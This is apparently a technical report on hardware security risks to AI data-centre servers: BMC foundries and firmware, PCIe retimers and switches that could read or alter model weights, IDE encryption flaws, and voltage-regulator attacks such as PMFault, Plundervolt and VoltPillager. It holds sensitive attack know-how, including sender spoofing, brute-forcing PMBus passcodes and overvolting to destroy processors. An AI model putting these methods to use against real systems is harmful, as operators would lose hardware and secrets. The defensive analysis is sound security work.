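Regulators use the index to judge mergers, but it is also relevant to security. Dividing it by 10,000 gives the chance that two chips picked at random from the market come from the same maker. That chance is 68% in the first case and 58% in the second, if the shares count chips rather than money. It is often higher within one company's data centres, because companies buy servers of the same design in large batches.

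### Which foundry, and how old a process

The AST2600 came out in 2019 and uses a 28-nanometre process, according to ServeTheHome's *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC*. That process only just counts as a mature node, and the 12-nanometre process used for its successor, the AST2700, is too advanced to count. ASPEED (2024) introduced the AST2700 as the first BMC on a 12-nanometre process and expected mass production in 2025. In May 2025 ASPEED told Taipei Times that TSMC would make the chip and that volume production would start in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the ASPEED chips in today's AI racks are therefore probably still 28-nanometre parts, but the share of 12-nanometre ones should grow.

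TSMC makes both the AST2700 and NVIDIA's GPUs, so the common claim about older processes and separate plants is only partly right for BMCs. The AST2700's 12-nanometre process is older than the 3-nanometre one used for NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, and the two need different production lines. An attacker who recruited an engineer on the 12-nanometre line would not reach the GPUs, but one with access to the systems where TSMC receives and prepares customers' design files might reach both chips. TSMC runs 12-nanometre-class lines in Taiwan and in Nanjing, China, and ASPEED did not specify a site.

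The foundry for the AST2600 is harder to establish. ASPEED's *Sustainability Management* page describes a move from 40 nanometres towards 12 but doesn't name a foundry.

Nuvoton owns a small factory, but it uses six-inch silicon wafers, where modern plants use twelve-inch ones. Its newest processes have features of 0.35 to 0.5 microns and suit power and high-voltage parts. A BMC with several processor cores needs much smaller features, so other companies must make its wafers. In its annual report, Nuvoton identifies its wafer suppliers only by letter. Supplier K, a company with ties to Nuvoton, accounted for 38% of purchases in 2023, and the unrelated Supplier A for 21%.

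TSMC is one of Nuvoton's foundries. TechInsights' *Nuvoton MAD025_ABC 4 Mb ReRAM TSMC 40 nm ULP Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2025) identifies TSMC's 40-nanometre process in another Nuvoton chip, but this does not show who makes Nuvoton's BMCs. If TSMC makes them too, an operator that bought BMCs from both designers would have two designs but still depend on one foundry.

Packaging and testing are no easier to trace. ASPEED lists a 624-pin package for the AST2600 and a 676-pin one for the AST2700, but doesn't name the contractors that assemble them. The company has hired packaging and testing specialists to deal with its suppliers, which implies that other firms do the work. Nuvoton's annual report describes packaging and final testing as steps in production without naming who carries them out. An operator that wants to know who handled its BMCs between the wafer and the server board would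 have to ask the chip companies, and perhaps sign a confidentiality agreement.

ASPEED's sustainability page describes supply-chain risk in terms of shortages, price rises and natural disasters. The company plans to audit how well foundries would cope with a disaster and is considering adding suppliers. A second foundry would need its own masks, so tampering at one plant would affect only part of the output, but more people would have a chance to tamper.

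Tampering at ASPEED's own offices may be a greater concern than tampering at the foundry. Rekhi and colleagues rate a designer and an integrator working together near the top of their danger scale, so they would presumably look at the offices first. In 2022 ASPEED obtained ISO 27001 certification, a general standard for information security, and gave all 120 employees security training. Such measures help against outside hackers and stolen files but would do much less to stop a trusted engineer from adding a circuit to the design.

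### Logic that changes after manufacture

The AST1840, one of ASPEED's newest management chips, is a satellite controller, which gives the BMC more connections and manages part of a system on its behalf. *ASPEED Technology and Lattice Semiconductor Announce Strategic Partnership* (2026) describes it as an Arm processor combined with a Lattice FPGA, due in the third quarter of 2026. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a block of logic whose circuits the customer can define, and later redefine, by loading a configuration file, so part of the chip's hardware can be changed much like firmware.

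Server makers want programmable logic because it lets them adapt the chip to a new board without ordering new silicon. An attacker who could replace the configuration file could add a circuit without access to a factory, and a laboratory that opened the chip would find only the standard programmable logic. As with malicious firmware, loading a clean copy of the file would normally remove the circuit. The AST1840 supports Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, so it has a way to check its start-up code.

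The risk is not entirely new, because Lattice already sells control FPGAs as separate parts for server boards. The AST1840 moves that function into the management chip, so an operator has fewer chips to check but depends on two designers for one of them. Nuvoton sells its own satellite controller, the NPCM5mnx, which RadioRadar describes as an Arm processor with Caliptra.

### Two families of firmware

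The firmware market is concentrated as well. Many server makers license MegaRAC from AMI, ASPEED's software partner since 2005. Others base their firmware on OpenBMC, which became a Linux Foundation project in 2018 with backing from Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft.

BMCs from different makers can run the same firmware. OpenBMC, for example, works on both ASPEED's and Nuvoton's chips. Servers from the same brand can also run different firmware. HPE writes its own firmware for iLO, but its Cray XD670, an eight-GPU AI server, ran AMI's MegaRAC. CVE-2024-54085, the MegaRAC flaw that attackers have exploited, affected that server as well as servers from ASUS and ASRock Rack.

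OpenBMC can spread mistakes in the same way, though each company keeps its own version and chooses which features to include. But an operator can read OpenBMC's code, build it and compare the result with what a server is running. With MegaRAC, an operator has to trust AMI and the server maker unless it has a licence to see the source. A malicious change by an AMI developer could reach several brands of server through routine updates, without help from ASPEED or any foundry.

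udn reported in November that suppliers are combining the firmware for control FPGAs and BMCs into packages that work across platforms. This saves server makers a lot of work, but one vendor's update then reaches more kinds of chip.

### Why buyers cannot easily switch

ASPEED's main difficulty in 2026 has been getting enough chips made, and Lin said in June that supply was limiting growth. By 4 September, orders for 2027 exceeded the company's revenue for all of 2026, which had never happened before, according to udn's *信驊2027訂單爆棚 林鴻明：下半年逐季成長、明年量價齊揚*. Sales had grown by more than 60% in the first half of 2026, but Lin thought this modest because some customers' demand had more than doubled. ASPEED's revenue in 2025 was NT\$9.08 billion, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. If revenue grows as fast in all of 2026 as it did in the first half, the orders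 for 2027 are worth more than NT\$14.5 billion. Lin expected the shortage to ease from late 2026 and further in early 2027.

The shortage seems to be helping Nuvoton, which has gained new customers, but most buyers can't switch quickly. Even ASPEED's own AST2600 and AST2700 have different numbers of pins, so a board designed for one will not accept the other. Moving to Nuvoton would mean a new board layout as well as adapting and testing the firmware. ASPEED has already won places in server designs for 2028, although customers have not yet placed those orders.

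Buyers have little financial reason to try. ASPEED's chips sell for less than \$20 on average, so the 71 in a rack worth millions would cost under \$1,420. Lin said suppliers had raised their prices by more than 10% and that passing the increase on to customers was going smoothly.

Scarcity can also make a chip's history harder to trace. Taipei Times (2024) reported that ASPEED's revenue fell 40% in 2023, after customers stockpiled BMCs in 2022 for fear of shortages. Stockpiled chips spend longer in warehouses, and if a buyer resells its surplus, the chips pass through parties that ASPEED never dealt with. The backlog for 2027 gives buyers a similar reason to stockpile.

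If the AST2600's silicon had a serious flaw, operators could not expect to replace the chips in a working fleet, because there would be no spare supply and no compatible part from another maker. They would have to patch the firmware, switch off the affected features where possible, and restrict access to the management network. The industry dealt with Pantsdown, a flaw in ASPEED's older chips, in much the same way.

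## PCIe retimers and switches

In an eight-GPU server, a model's weights cross PCIe on their way to the GPUs, usually unencrypted. A tampered PCIe retimer or switch on that path could read them without breaking into anything else, whereas an attacker inside a BMC has to go through the host. The tampered chip would still need a way to send the weights out, because an ordinary retimer or switch has no network port.

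### One block of data, from memory to GPU

Suppose a server loading a model has copied part of it from storage into the host's main memory. Software on the host gives a GPU the starting address and length of that part, and the GPU fetches it by direct memory access (DMA), sending read requests to the processor. Each request contains a memory address, a length, the GPU's identity on the PCIe system and a tag, a short number that identifies the request. The processor replies with packets of data that repeat the tag, so the GPU can match each reply to its request.

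SNIA's *Everything You Wanted to Know About PCIe*, a storage industry tutorial, describes how a device builds a packet in layers. The transaction layer combines the data with a header containing the address or other routing information. The data link layer adds a sequence number and a checksum. The physical layer turns the packet into electrical signals and spreads it over several lanes, each a set of wires that carries data in both directions.

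PCIe 5 moves 32 gigabits a second over each lane. A GPU normally has 16 lanes, so about 64 gigabytes a second can flow each way. According to NVIDIA, the four GPUs in a GB300 tray have 1,152 gigabytes of memory in total, or 288 each. A 16-lane PCIe 5 link could fill 288 gigabytes of memory in about four and a half seconds.

PCIe 6 doubles the speed by using four voltage levels instead of two (SiliconANGLE, 2025). These levels are closer together, so errors are more likely. The PCIe 6 standard allows the signal to lose up to 32 decibels crossing the board, which leaves about 1/1,600 of its original power. If a link would lose more than that, the designer needs better board material, better circuits at the ends or a retimer.

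Broadcom product manager Sreenivas Bagalkote says in Gazettabyte's *Broadcom’s silicon for the PCI Express 6.0 era* that a link can tolerate 40 decibels of loss when Broadcom chips are at both ends. That margin lets a designer leave out some retimers.

### What a tampered retimer could do

Besides recovering the data and resending it with a clean clock signal, a retimer takes part in link training. When a server starts, the chips at the two ends of a link exchange known patterns to agree on a speed and adjust their circuits to the wiring between them. A retimer divides that wiring into two stretches that need separate adjustment, so it has to join the exchange. It forwards most of the patterns and changes a few fields, including one that shows a retimer is present.

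After training, the retimer forwards traffic without interpreting addresses. It has no address of its own, so it doesn't appear in an operating system's list of PCIe devices. At most, the port at the end of the link records that a retimer is there.

A malicious retimer could read every packet on its link. PCIe scrambles the bits only to make the signal easier to receive, and it uses a public pattern. The retimer could also alter data. The checksum guards against noise and involves no secret, so the retimer could compute a matching one for an altered packet. Checking a model's weights in host memory, before they cross the link, would miss the change, but a check that the GPU runs after loading would catch it.

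Dropping packets is easier still, and would look like a bad connection. A retimer can't misroute packets, because it has only two ends. It could in principle insert its own packets and pose as the GPU to the host, because unencrypted PCIe doesn't authenticate the sender. That would be harder, because both ends of the link count what they send and receive. The host's IOMMU, which checks memory requests from devices, would also limit forged requests to memory that the host had granted to that GPU.

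These are deductions from how retimers work, and there seems to be no published demonstration of an attack from inside one. An attacker would also have trouble getting data out, which the BMC researchers did not. A retimer can read data at 64 gigabytes a second but has almost nowhere to store it, and the sideband bus is too slow to send out a large model in a reasonable time. A retimer on a network card's link could try to hide data in outgoing traffic, but only in packets that the card accepts.

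When Marvell launched its retimers in 2024, an analyst at 650 Group estimated that an eight-GPU server might contain 16 or more retimers, New Electronics reported. Some retimers are in cables rather than on circuit boards. Astera Labs, for example, puts its Aries retimers into modules that cable makers build into the ends of active cables. A technician can swap a cable in seconds, and someone inspecting circuit boards wouldn't find the chip.

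Retimers have replaced redrivers on many links. A redriver offers an attacker fewer opportunities because it simply amplifies the signal and never recovers the data. Retimers also cost more, use more power and add complexity (Texas Instruments, 2021), but at PCIe 5 and PCIe 6 speeds redrivers suit only the less demanding links.

### Switches and isolation

When the GPU's read request reaches a PCIe switch, the switch compares the address in the header with the range assigned to each of its ports. The host's firmware or operating system sets these ranges at start-up. The switch routes replies by the requester's ID instead of by address. It can also send packets from one device to another, for example from a GPU to a network card, without involving the processor. AI servers rely on this heavily because it is faster and keeps the processor free.

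According to Bagalkote, an eight-GPU server typically has four switches, one for each pair of GPUs, which also connect the processors, network cards and storage drives. A tampered switch would therefore be on the path to two GPUs, while a tampered retimer on a GPU's link would be on the path to only one.

Switches also enforce isolation. The IOMMU is in the host, so it can't check packets that go directly from one device to another. PCIe's Access Control Services (ACS) can make the switch send these packets up to the host for checking. This slows traffic between GPUs and network cards, so operators who run AI workloads directly on the hardware often turn ACS off. The switch's address ranges are then the main control on which devices can reach each other.

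Some switches connect more than one host. Microchip's Switchtec Gen 6 switches offer non-transparent bridging, which connects separate hosts while keeping their address spaces apart, so the switch is the boundary between the hosts (Microchip, 2025).

A malicious switch could do everything a malicious retimer could, and to several devices at once. It could also send packets to the wrong place or copy them to a second device. ACS can check that a packet's stated sender is the device on that port, but the switch itself makes this check. A malicious switch could put a false sender on a packet, and the IOMMU would then apply the wrong device's permissions. The IOMMU would still protect host memory not granted to any device below the switch, but it could not keep the memory granted to each device separate. The switch could reach the buffers that hold weights on their way to the GPUs.

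### Encryption on the link

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) is an optional PCIe feature that encrypts packets and detects changes to them. The PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, published it in late 2021 as an addition to the existing specification and then included it in PCIe 6.0, so some PCIe 5 devices also support it.

IDE uses AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and adds a code that, unlike the ordinary checksum, only someone with the key can compute. According to Cadence, which sells chip-design software, IDE encrypts the data in each packet and protects the whole packet, header included, against changes. The header stays readable because a switch needs the address in it.

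There are two ways to use IDE. Link IDE encrypts a single hop between two directly connected ports. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, explains that two such ports fail to set up a secure connection if someone unexpectedly puts a switch between them. But a legitimate switch on the path decrypts every packet and encrypts it again, because it is the end of one hop and the start of the next. Selective IDE encrypts packets from one end of the path to the other, and switches in between pass them on without the key.

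Retimers get no key in either case. IDE operates above the data link layer, while a retimer works on the electrical signal below it.

| Protection | What a retimer can read | What a switch between host and GPU can read |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Everything |
| Link IDE, hop by hop | Headers only | Everything |
| Selective IDE, end to end | Headers only | Headers only |
| Software encrypts the data before sending | Headers and the encrypted data's layout | Headers and the encrypted data's layout |

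The last row is an older approach that needs no support from PCIe. NVIDIA's H100 uses it for confidential computing. The driver encrypts data before it leaves the virtual machine's protected memory, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival.

End-to-end encryption would stop a malicious chip on the path from reading the weights, and IDE would detect most attempts to change them. The chip could still read addresses, sizes and timing, and could drop packets.

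Encryption is useless if one end gives the key to the wrong device. A malicious switch that could pass itself off as the GPU would simply become the other end of the encrypted stream. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) deals with this for the protected virtual machines of confidential computing, which run in what the standard calls a trusted execution environment (TEE). As Solomon describes it, TDISP works in stages:

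1. The host's security manager and the device authenticate each other with cryptographic certificates.
2. They exchange keys and set up an encrypted path, normally with selective IDE.
3. The device locks the settings of the part of itself that the virtual machine will use.
4. The virtual machine accepts the device. If anyone later changes the locked settings, the device must report it.

IDE is relevant to privately owned data centres as well as shared ones, because the threats that Solomon lists for it include "co-opted PCIe switches". A switch that someone altered before delivery already has the position that an intruder would need laboratory equipment and access to a running server to reach. Solomon recalls that engineers regarded such an intruder as extremely unlikely until companies moved their work to shared data centres, so a company that trained models in its own building once had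 little reason to want IDE.

### How much of this AI servers use in 2026

No one seems to publish a count of AI servers that run with IDE or TDISP switched on. The share is probably small, because the processor, the accelerator and the host's software all have to support the features, and the software was late. A patch to make Linux detect whether a device supports selective IDE, part of the kernel's *PCI/IDE* series, was still under review in July 2025. According to Intel (2025), TDX Connect, its technology for extending protected virtual machines to PCIe devices, had not had its first production release by 9 December 2025. Companies that install servers in batches and keep them for years are unlikely to have switched much of their fleet over in the following twelve months.

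Demand is also lower than the technology's usefulness would suggest. TDISP is for virtual machine owners who distrust the company running the server, but large AI developers often run training jobs directly on the hardware, with no virtual machine to protect. NVIDIA mentions better confidential computing on multi-GPU systems as a benefit of its ConnectX-8 network chips but gives no details.

### The December 2025 flaws

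On 9 December 2025 the PCI-SIG and several companies disclosed three weaknesses in the IDE specification. Four Intel employees had found them, according to The Hacker News (2025). CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) confirms all three.

CVE-2025-9612 concerns the order of packets. PCIe lets some kinds of packet overtake others but forbids certain cases. For example, if a device writes data to memory and then answers a read, the answer normally must not arrive before the data, because the receiver may then act on an old value. IDE counts writes, reads and replies separately, which is probably why a forbidden reordering between them could go unnoticed.

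CVE-2025-9613 concerns the tags that match PCIe replies to requests. After a request times out, the requester may reuse its tag. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) explains that the specification gave too little guidance on this, so a late reply could end up in the wrong security context.

CVE-2025-9614 can arise when a device passes from one user to another. If the two ends don't clear old traffic and change the keys properly, a delayed write from the previous user may take effect in the new user's session.

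None of the three flaws reveals an encryption key. They score only 1.8 out of 10 on the current scale, partly because the scores assume an attacker who has privileged access to the server and can carry out a complex attack. A tampered switch would not need that access. It already stores and forwards packets, so delaying or reordering them is close to its normal work. A retimer is much less suited to this because it passes bits straight through. The attack would still be complex and the expected damage limited, so the flaws weaken selective IDE's protection against a malicious switch but do not remove it.

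CERT lists two organizations as affected (AMD and Intel), four as not affected (Dell, F5, Keysight and NVIDIA) and 19 as unknown. The affected Intel products include Xeon 6, the processor in NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX B300. No specialist maker of retimers or PCIe switches is on the list. A switch that only forwards selective streams has no key, so it needs no fix, but one that supports link IDE decrypts packets and could have the same faults.

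The PCI-SIG has drafted a fix for versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the PCIe standard, which makers can also apply to PCIe 5 products. Operators will receive it mainly as firmware updates. CERT warns that operating systems and applications may not be able to detect the problem, so operators have to ask suppliers whether they have applied the fix.

### Firmware, sideband access and fleet software

Retimers and switches both run firmware. Microchip's Switchtec Gen 6 has a built-in processor, and Astera Labs puts microcontrollers into all its products. A small microcontroller can't process 64 gigabytes a second, so a retimer's data probably passes through fixed circuits that the firmware only configures. Malicious retimer firmware could slow a link, shut it down or report false readings, but reading or altering packets in general would probably require a change to the silicon. A switch's firmware can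 manage its ports and isolation settings, so someone who replaced it might be able to redirect traffic without a hardware trojan.

Broadcom builds logic analyzers, circuits that record the chip's activity for debugging, into its PCIe retimers. These probably record events such as errors and link training steps, not long stretches of data. Still, an attacker who could misuse one would have less to add to the chip.

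Engineers can connect to the chips in several ways. Microchip's diagnostic software, ChipLink, reaches a switch over PCIe itself or through sideband connections, including a serial port, a two-wire bus and a debugging interface. In a working server, the BMC is usually on some of the same buses. An attacker who controlled the BMC could try to load altered firmware, and success would depend on whether the chip checks signatures. Microchip advertises secure boot and a root of trust. NVIDIA says ConnectX-8 accepts only officially approved firmware, whether it comes from the host, the network or the BMC.

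Astera Labs goes further than the others in linking its chips to fleet software. Its COSMOS software runs partly on microcontrollers inside the chips and partly on the customer's operating system, according to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2025. Customers use it to configure and monitor links, manage fleets and customize how the chips behave. Marvell also offers telemetry and fleet management with its retimers.

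This software helps operators spot a failing link before it stops a training run. It also gives an attacker a way to tamper with chips without going through a foundry. Someone who altered a COSMOS release could reach many chips through a normal update. They would also have code on the customer's hosts, which would probably be more useful to them than control of a retimer. A change to one customer's customized version would not spread to other customers, but fewer people would have a chance to notice it.

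A tampered chip's readings are not good evidence about the chip itself. An operator can compare what the retimer or switch reports with the error counts that the processor and the GPU keep on their own at the two ends of the link.

### Who makes them

Broadcom is probably the largest supplier of PCIe switches for AI servers. Around the launch of its PCIe 6 chips in early 2025, the company estimated that its PCIe 5 switches were in more than 400 AI server designs and in 80% to 90% of all AI servers in use, Gazettabyte reported. The percentage is a share of servers, not of chips or revenue.

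SemiAnalysis's 2024 figure for Astera Labs, more than 80% of AI servers, has the same limit. The two figures don't conflict, because Astera's chips were then mostly retimers, and one server can contain both retimers and switches. If both figures held for the same servers, at least 60% of them would contain chips from both companies. An operator may therefore have two single points of failure in series on the same path.

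Astera's revenue rose from \$115.8 million in 2023 to \$852.5 million in 2025, and its three biggest end customers accounted for about 86% of the 2025 total. Burke (2026) reports in *Astera Labs Q2 FY 2026 Earnings Pull Scorpio Switch Leadership Forward* that revenue reached \$392.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, with more than half coming from PCIe 6 products. Astera expected its Scorpio switches to overtake its Aries retimers as its largest product family in the third quarter. It now competes with Broadcom in both switches and retimers.

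Marvell announced its Alaska P retimers in 2024. Microchip's Switchtec Gen 6 switches, announced in October 2025, have up to 160 lanes and were then available only as samples. Astera also lists Credo, Rambus, Shanghai's Montage Technology and Taiwan's Parade Technologies among its main competitors. There don't seem to be reliable market share figures for any of these companies. Retimers follow a common standard, so one maker's part can do much the same job as another's. That makes Montage relevant to buyers who want to avoid either Chinese or American suppliers.

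### Are they mature-node parts?

The current generation is not, wherever the maker gives the process.

| Maker | Product | Process | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astera Labs | Aries retimers, Scorpio switches | Not given | TSMC |
| Broadcom | PCIe 6 switches and retimers | 5 nm | Not named |
| Marvell | Alaska P PCIe 6 retimers | 5 nm | Not named |
| Microchip | Switchtec Gen 6 switches | 3 nm | Not named |

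Broadcom and Marvell give the manufacturing process in their product announcements but not the foundry. When these chips came out, only TSMC and Samsung made 5-nanometre chips in volume for other companies. TSMC also makes NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, on a process from its 5-nanometre family, so some of these support chips may well come from the same group of factories as the accelerators they connect.

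So the common claim that these chips are made on older processes in separate plants is mostly wrong, at least for PCIe 6. PCIe 6 chips need newer processes because of their speed. They have to distinguish four voltage levels 32 billion times a second on each lane, and a 16-lane retimer has to do this in both directions without overheating. Marvell's 16-lane retimer uses about 10 watts even at 5 nanometres.

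It is less clear which manufacturing processes earlier generations use. In its March 2024 announcement, Broadcom described its PCIe 5 and PCIe 6 retimers as 5-nanometre, so some PCIe 5 parts also use advanced processes. The slow PCIe 3 switches that still do minor jobs on server boards belong to a design generation from the early 2010s, and many may well be mature-node parts.

Astera is the only one of the four to name its packaging companies in these documents. Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Amkor Technology package and test its chips. Astera says it can trace every product, which would help an operator find the affected batch once tampering was discovered but would not reveal the tampering.

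The design stage may be more exposed than manufacturing. Astera has research offices in seven countries and runs its chip-design software, including physical layout, on cloud computers, which lets it simulate thousands of tests in parallel. The files a tamperer would need are therefore on rented machines, so the security of Astera's cloud accounts matters as well as that of TSMC's factories.

### When the network chip is also the switch

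NVIDIA is removing separate PCIe switches from its own designs. According to NVIDIA, an older eight-GPU server needed two to four of them to connect GPUs with one another and with network cards. Newer designs instead use the 48-lane PCIe 6 switch inside the ConnectX-8 network chip. The HGX B300, NVIDIA's eight-GPU board, has eight of these chips. ServeTheHome's *This is the NVIDIA MGX PCIe Switch Board with ConnectX-8* describes a board with four, which replaces the traditional switch board in servers that use plug-in GPU cards.

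This gives operators one fewer company to trust, because there is no longer a Broadcom or Microchip chip in the data path. Buyers of NVIDIA systems already depend on NVIDIA completely, since a malicious GPU could do anything with the weights.

The disadvantage is that a tampered ConnectX-8 could both read the traffic between host and GPU and send it out of the server, because it has the PCIe switch and an 800-gigabit network connection in the same package. A tampered stand-alone switch can also read the traffic but needs a network card to send it out.

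This is less of a change than it first appears, because network cards could already exchange data directly with GPU memory. A tampered card in an older server might have asked a GPU for data it should not have requested. ConnectX-8 now also handles traffic not meant for the network, such as weights on their way from the host. In NVIDIA's design with plug-in cards, even data passing between GPUs in the same server leaves it through the network chips if the GPUs are attached to different processors, so the operator's network switches handle that data too.

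In the GB200 and GB300 racks, the main route for weights bypasses the built-in switch. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025) shows that each Grace processor in the tray connects to its GPUs through NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip link. SemiAnalysis gives its speed as up to 450 gigabytes a second each way, about seven times that of a 16-lane PCIe 5 link. Weights cross PCIe earlier, when they arrive in the host from the BlueField card or the local drives, and can cross it again when GPUs exchange data with other racks through the network chips.

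Norton's diagram also includes a small PCIe 3 switch that NVIDIA's component list leaves out. It connects one of the processors to the BMC, a USB controller and a 1-gigabit network port. Model weights don't need to pass through it, but a tampered switch could try to read host memory by DMA, and the IOMMU would be the main obstacle.

Cloud companies that design their own accelerators are moving in the opposite direction. Scorpio X-Series switches connect accelerators to one another, as NVLink switches do in an NVIDIA rack, and Burke reports that they are in volume production for Astera's first customers. A tampered Scorpio X-Series switch would handle the traffic between accelerators, with no NVIDIA chip on the path.

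## Voltage regulators and their controllers

Someone who controls the voltage a regulator supplies can destroy a processor, switch it off or make it miscalculate, because every calculation in the server depends on that voltage. Someone who can read the regulator's measurements can also learn something about the work the processor is doing. The regulator carries none of the server's data, so a tampered one could not copy a model's weights off a wire as a tampered PCIe switch could.

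### How a regulator feeds an accelerator

An accelerator's cores run at a little under 1 volt, which raises the current further. At 0.8 volts, a 1,400-watt GPU would draw 1,750 amperes if all its power came through the core supply. Electronic Design's *POL Converters Feed Proliferating Power Rails in AI Chips* gives a requirement of several thousand amperes for chips like NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU, which presumably allows for brief surges when many cores start work at once.

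A regulator produces the low voltage by switching its 12-volt input on and off, typically several hundred thousand times a second. Each power stage contains two transistor switches, one connected to the 12-volt supply and the other to ground, and only one is on at a time. A coil and a bank of capacitors smooth the pulses into a steady voltage. The output is the input multiplied by $D$, the fraction of the time that the upper switch is on:

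$$V_{\text{out}} = D \times V_{\text{in}}$$

The upper switch has to be on about 7% of the time to convert 12 volts to 0.8. If it were on 25% of the time, the output would be 3 volts, nearly four times what the GPU needs.

Engineers call one power stage with its coil a phase. If each phase carries 50 amperes, the GPU above needs 35 of them. The controller staggers the phases' pulses so their ripples largely cancel, and turns some phases off when the load is light. It also measures the output constantly and adjusts $D$ to keep the voltage on target.

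Modern controllers are digital and highly configurable. Circuit Digest's *Infineon expands AI data center voltage regulation (VR) portfolio* (2026) describes new controllers from the German chipmaker Infineon that each run three or four separate outputs. Board designers choose how many phases each output gets and the order in which they fire. Accelerators also need a growing number of smaller supplies, which often come from small regulators that combine the controller and switches in one package. Infineon's latest regulators of this kind deliver 6, 12 or 20 amperes each. A single accelerator board can therefore hold many controllers.

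### Why the controller matters more than the power stages

The processor requests a voltage from the controller over a dedicated link, such as SVID on Intel processors. The board's management chips, usually the BMC, use PMBus to read the controller's measurements, set its limits and sometimes change the voltage.

PMBus is an open standard that more than 40 companies have adopted. It runs over I2C wires at up to 1 megahertz. One chip starts each exchange by sending another chip's address, a command number and sometimes data. Some commands are standard, and each maker adds its own. The basic protocol doesn't authenticate the sender. Some regulators offer a passcode, but it is only 16 bits long, so an attacker could try all 65,536 values.

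A power stage usually has no PMBus address and no stored program. It receives pulses from the controller and sends back current and temperature readings. A tampered power stage could still do damage, because an upper switch that stayed on would connect the GPU's core supply to 12 volts. But the attacker would have to build in the trigger beforehand, perhaps a timer or an unusual pattern of pulses, and could not easily change the attack later.

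The controller has firmware, stored settings and a bus through which commands can arrive years after delivery. It also drives all the phases at once. An attacker may not need to tamper with it, since a genuine controller will execute harmful commands if nothing filters them. The published attacks on servers and PCs used genuine regulators in this way.

### Destroying a processor or switching it off

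In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) permanently destroyed two server processors using only software. They used a Supermicro X11SSL-CF board with an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 processor and an ASPEED AST2400 BMC. The attack needed root access to the host but no BMC password or physical access, because the BMC forwarded commands from the host to the voltage regulator.

The regulator came from Monolithic Power Systems (MPS), an American company. Software could make it ignore the processor's voltage requests, turn off its overcurrent protection and raise its output above the processor's specified maximum of 1.52 volts. Chen and Oswald reached about 2.84 volts for roughly a millisecond. After two such pulses the server would no longer start, and the same treatment destroyed a second, identical processor.

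The outcome was milder on an ASRock board with a regulator from Intersil, now part of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas. The MPS command sequence did not work there, and the researchers had no documentation for Intersil's commands. They could still turn the regulator off, which crashed the server. A remote power cycle left the server in an endless restart loop, so someone had to disconnect the power by hand.

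Chen and Oswald believe that all of Supermicro's 11th-generation boards are vulnerable, although they attempted overvolting on only one model. The 12th-generation board that Supermicro gave them resisted the attack. Its BMC accepts only signed firmware and filters commands to the regulator, and the host CPU is not connected to the regulator's PMBus. Supermicro had made these changes before it heard about PMFault.

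The researchers argue that signed BMC firmware is not enough, because other devices may share the bus, including plug-in PCIe cards on some boards. They recommend regulators with a voltage ceiling fixed in hardware, or a small chip that monitors the bus and blocks dangerous commands.

Neither measure would stop a hardware trojan inside the controller. The ceiling would be in the same chip the attacker altered, and a filter on the bus would not catch the trojan, which needs no command. Protection would have to come from a separate circuit that independently measures the output and cuts the 12-volt input in much less than a millisecond.

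Neither attack seems to have been publicly demonstrated on a data-centre accelerator. The physics would be the same, but whether commands could carry out either attack depends on the limits in each board's regulators, which makers rarely publish. A destroyed GPU would cost far more to replace than a small Xeon, and replacing it could take weeks if supply is short.

### Causing wrong answers

Lowering the voltage is subtler. A logic gate takes longer to switch when its supply voltage falls. If a signal does not arrive before the next tick of the clock, the chip stores a wrong bit. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the usual approximation for the delay:

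$$t_d \propto \frac{V_{dd}}{(V_{dd}-V_{th})^{\alpha}}$$

Here $V_{dd}$ is the supply voltage, $V_{th}$ is the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct, and $\alpha$ is a constant between about 1 and 2. If $V_{th}$ is 0.3 volts and $\alpha$ is 1.5, lowering the supply from 1.031 to 0.806 volts makes the gates about 36% slower.

Researchers first used this effect against Intel processors through a voltage setting that software could change. In *Plundervolt*, which they reported to Intel in June 2019, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues attacked Intel's SGX, which protects selected code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. They briefly lowered the voltage by 100 to 260 millivolts while an enclave was encrypting or signing data, and recovered secret keys from the faulty results. The attacker needed root access but no physical access.

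All nine SGX-capable Intel Core chips tested were vulnerable. The one Xeon tested, an older model without SGX, did not respond to the voltage setting. Additions kept working, but multiplications and encryption instructions failed, probably because their signals must pass through more gates in one clock cycle. Intel's fix let computer makers disable the setting and let a remote party verify through attestation that it was off.

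In *VoltPillager* (2020), Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues then bypassed the fix with a circuit board that cost about \$30. They attached it to the SVID wires between the processor and its regulator, then sent their own voltage requests. The regulator accepted these because SVID messages carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them. The team recovered keys from enclaves on fully updated Intel Core machines. Intel replied that SGX was not designed to withstand attacks that involve opening the case.

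PMFault removed the need for physical access. Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage through the BMC while an enclave on the Xeon computed RSA signatures, which are commonly used to prove identity. Intel's fix for Plundervolt didn't stop the attack, because the commands went through the BMC instead. SGX's attestation report doesn't cover the BMC, so a remote customer could not have noticed the attack. In 253 automated tests over about nine hours, 194 produced faults and 66 revealed the private key.

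One wrong signature can be enough because of a shortcut in RSA. The public key includes $N$, the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$. To save time, most software computes the signature in two halves, one modulo $p$ and the other modulo $q$, and combines them. Suppose that a fault spoils only the half modulo $p$. The faulty signature $s'$ of a message $m$ is still correct modulo $q$. With the public exponent $e$, anyone who knows the message can compute

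$$\gcd(s'^{\,e} - m,\; N) = q$$

and with $q$ they can work out the private key.

### Why neural networks are harder to attack this way

Neural networks tolerate errors much better than RSA does. Omidi and colleagues ran an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, at its normal clock speed but at the lowest voltage at which it was stable, and repeated a multiplication a billion times. Nearly all the wrong bits were in the part of the number that holds fine precision, and few were in the exponent, which sets its size. A trained model stayed almost exactly as accurate. Small image-recognition networks trained at the low voltage reached full accuracy and became somewhat harder to fool with manipulated images.

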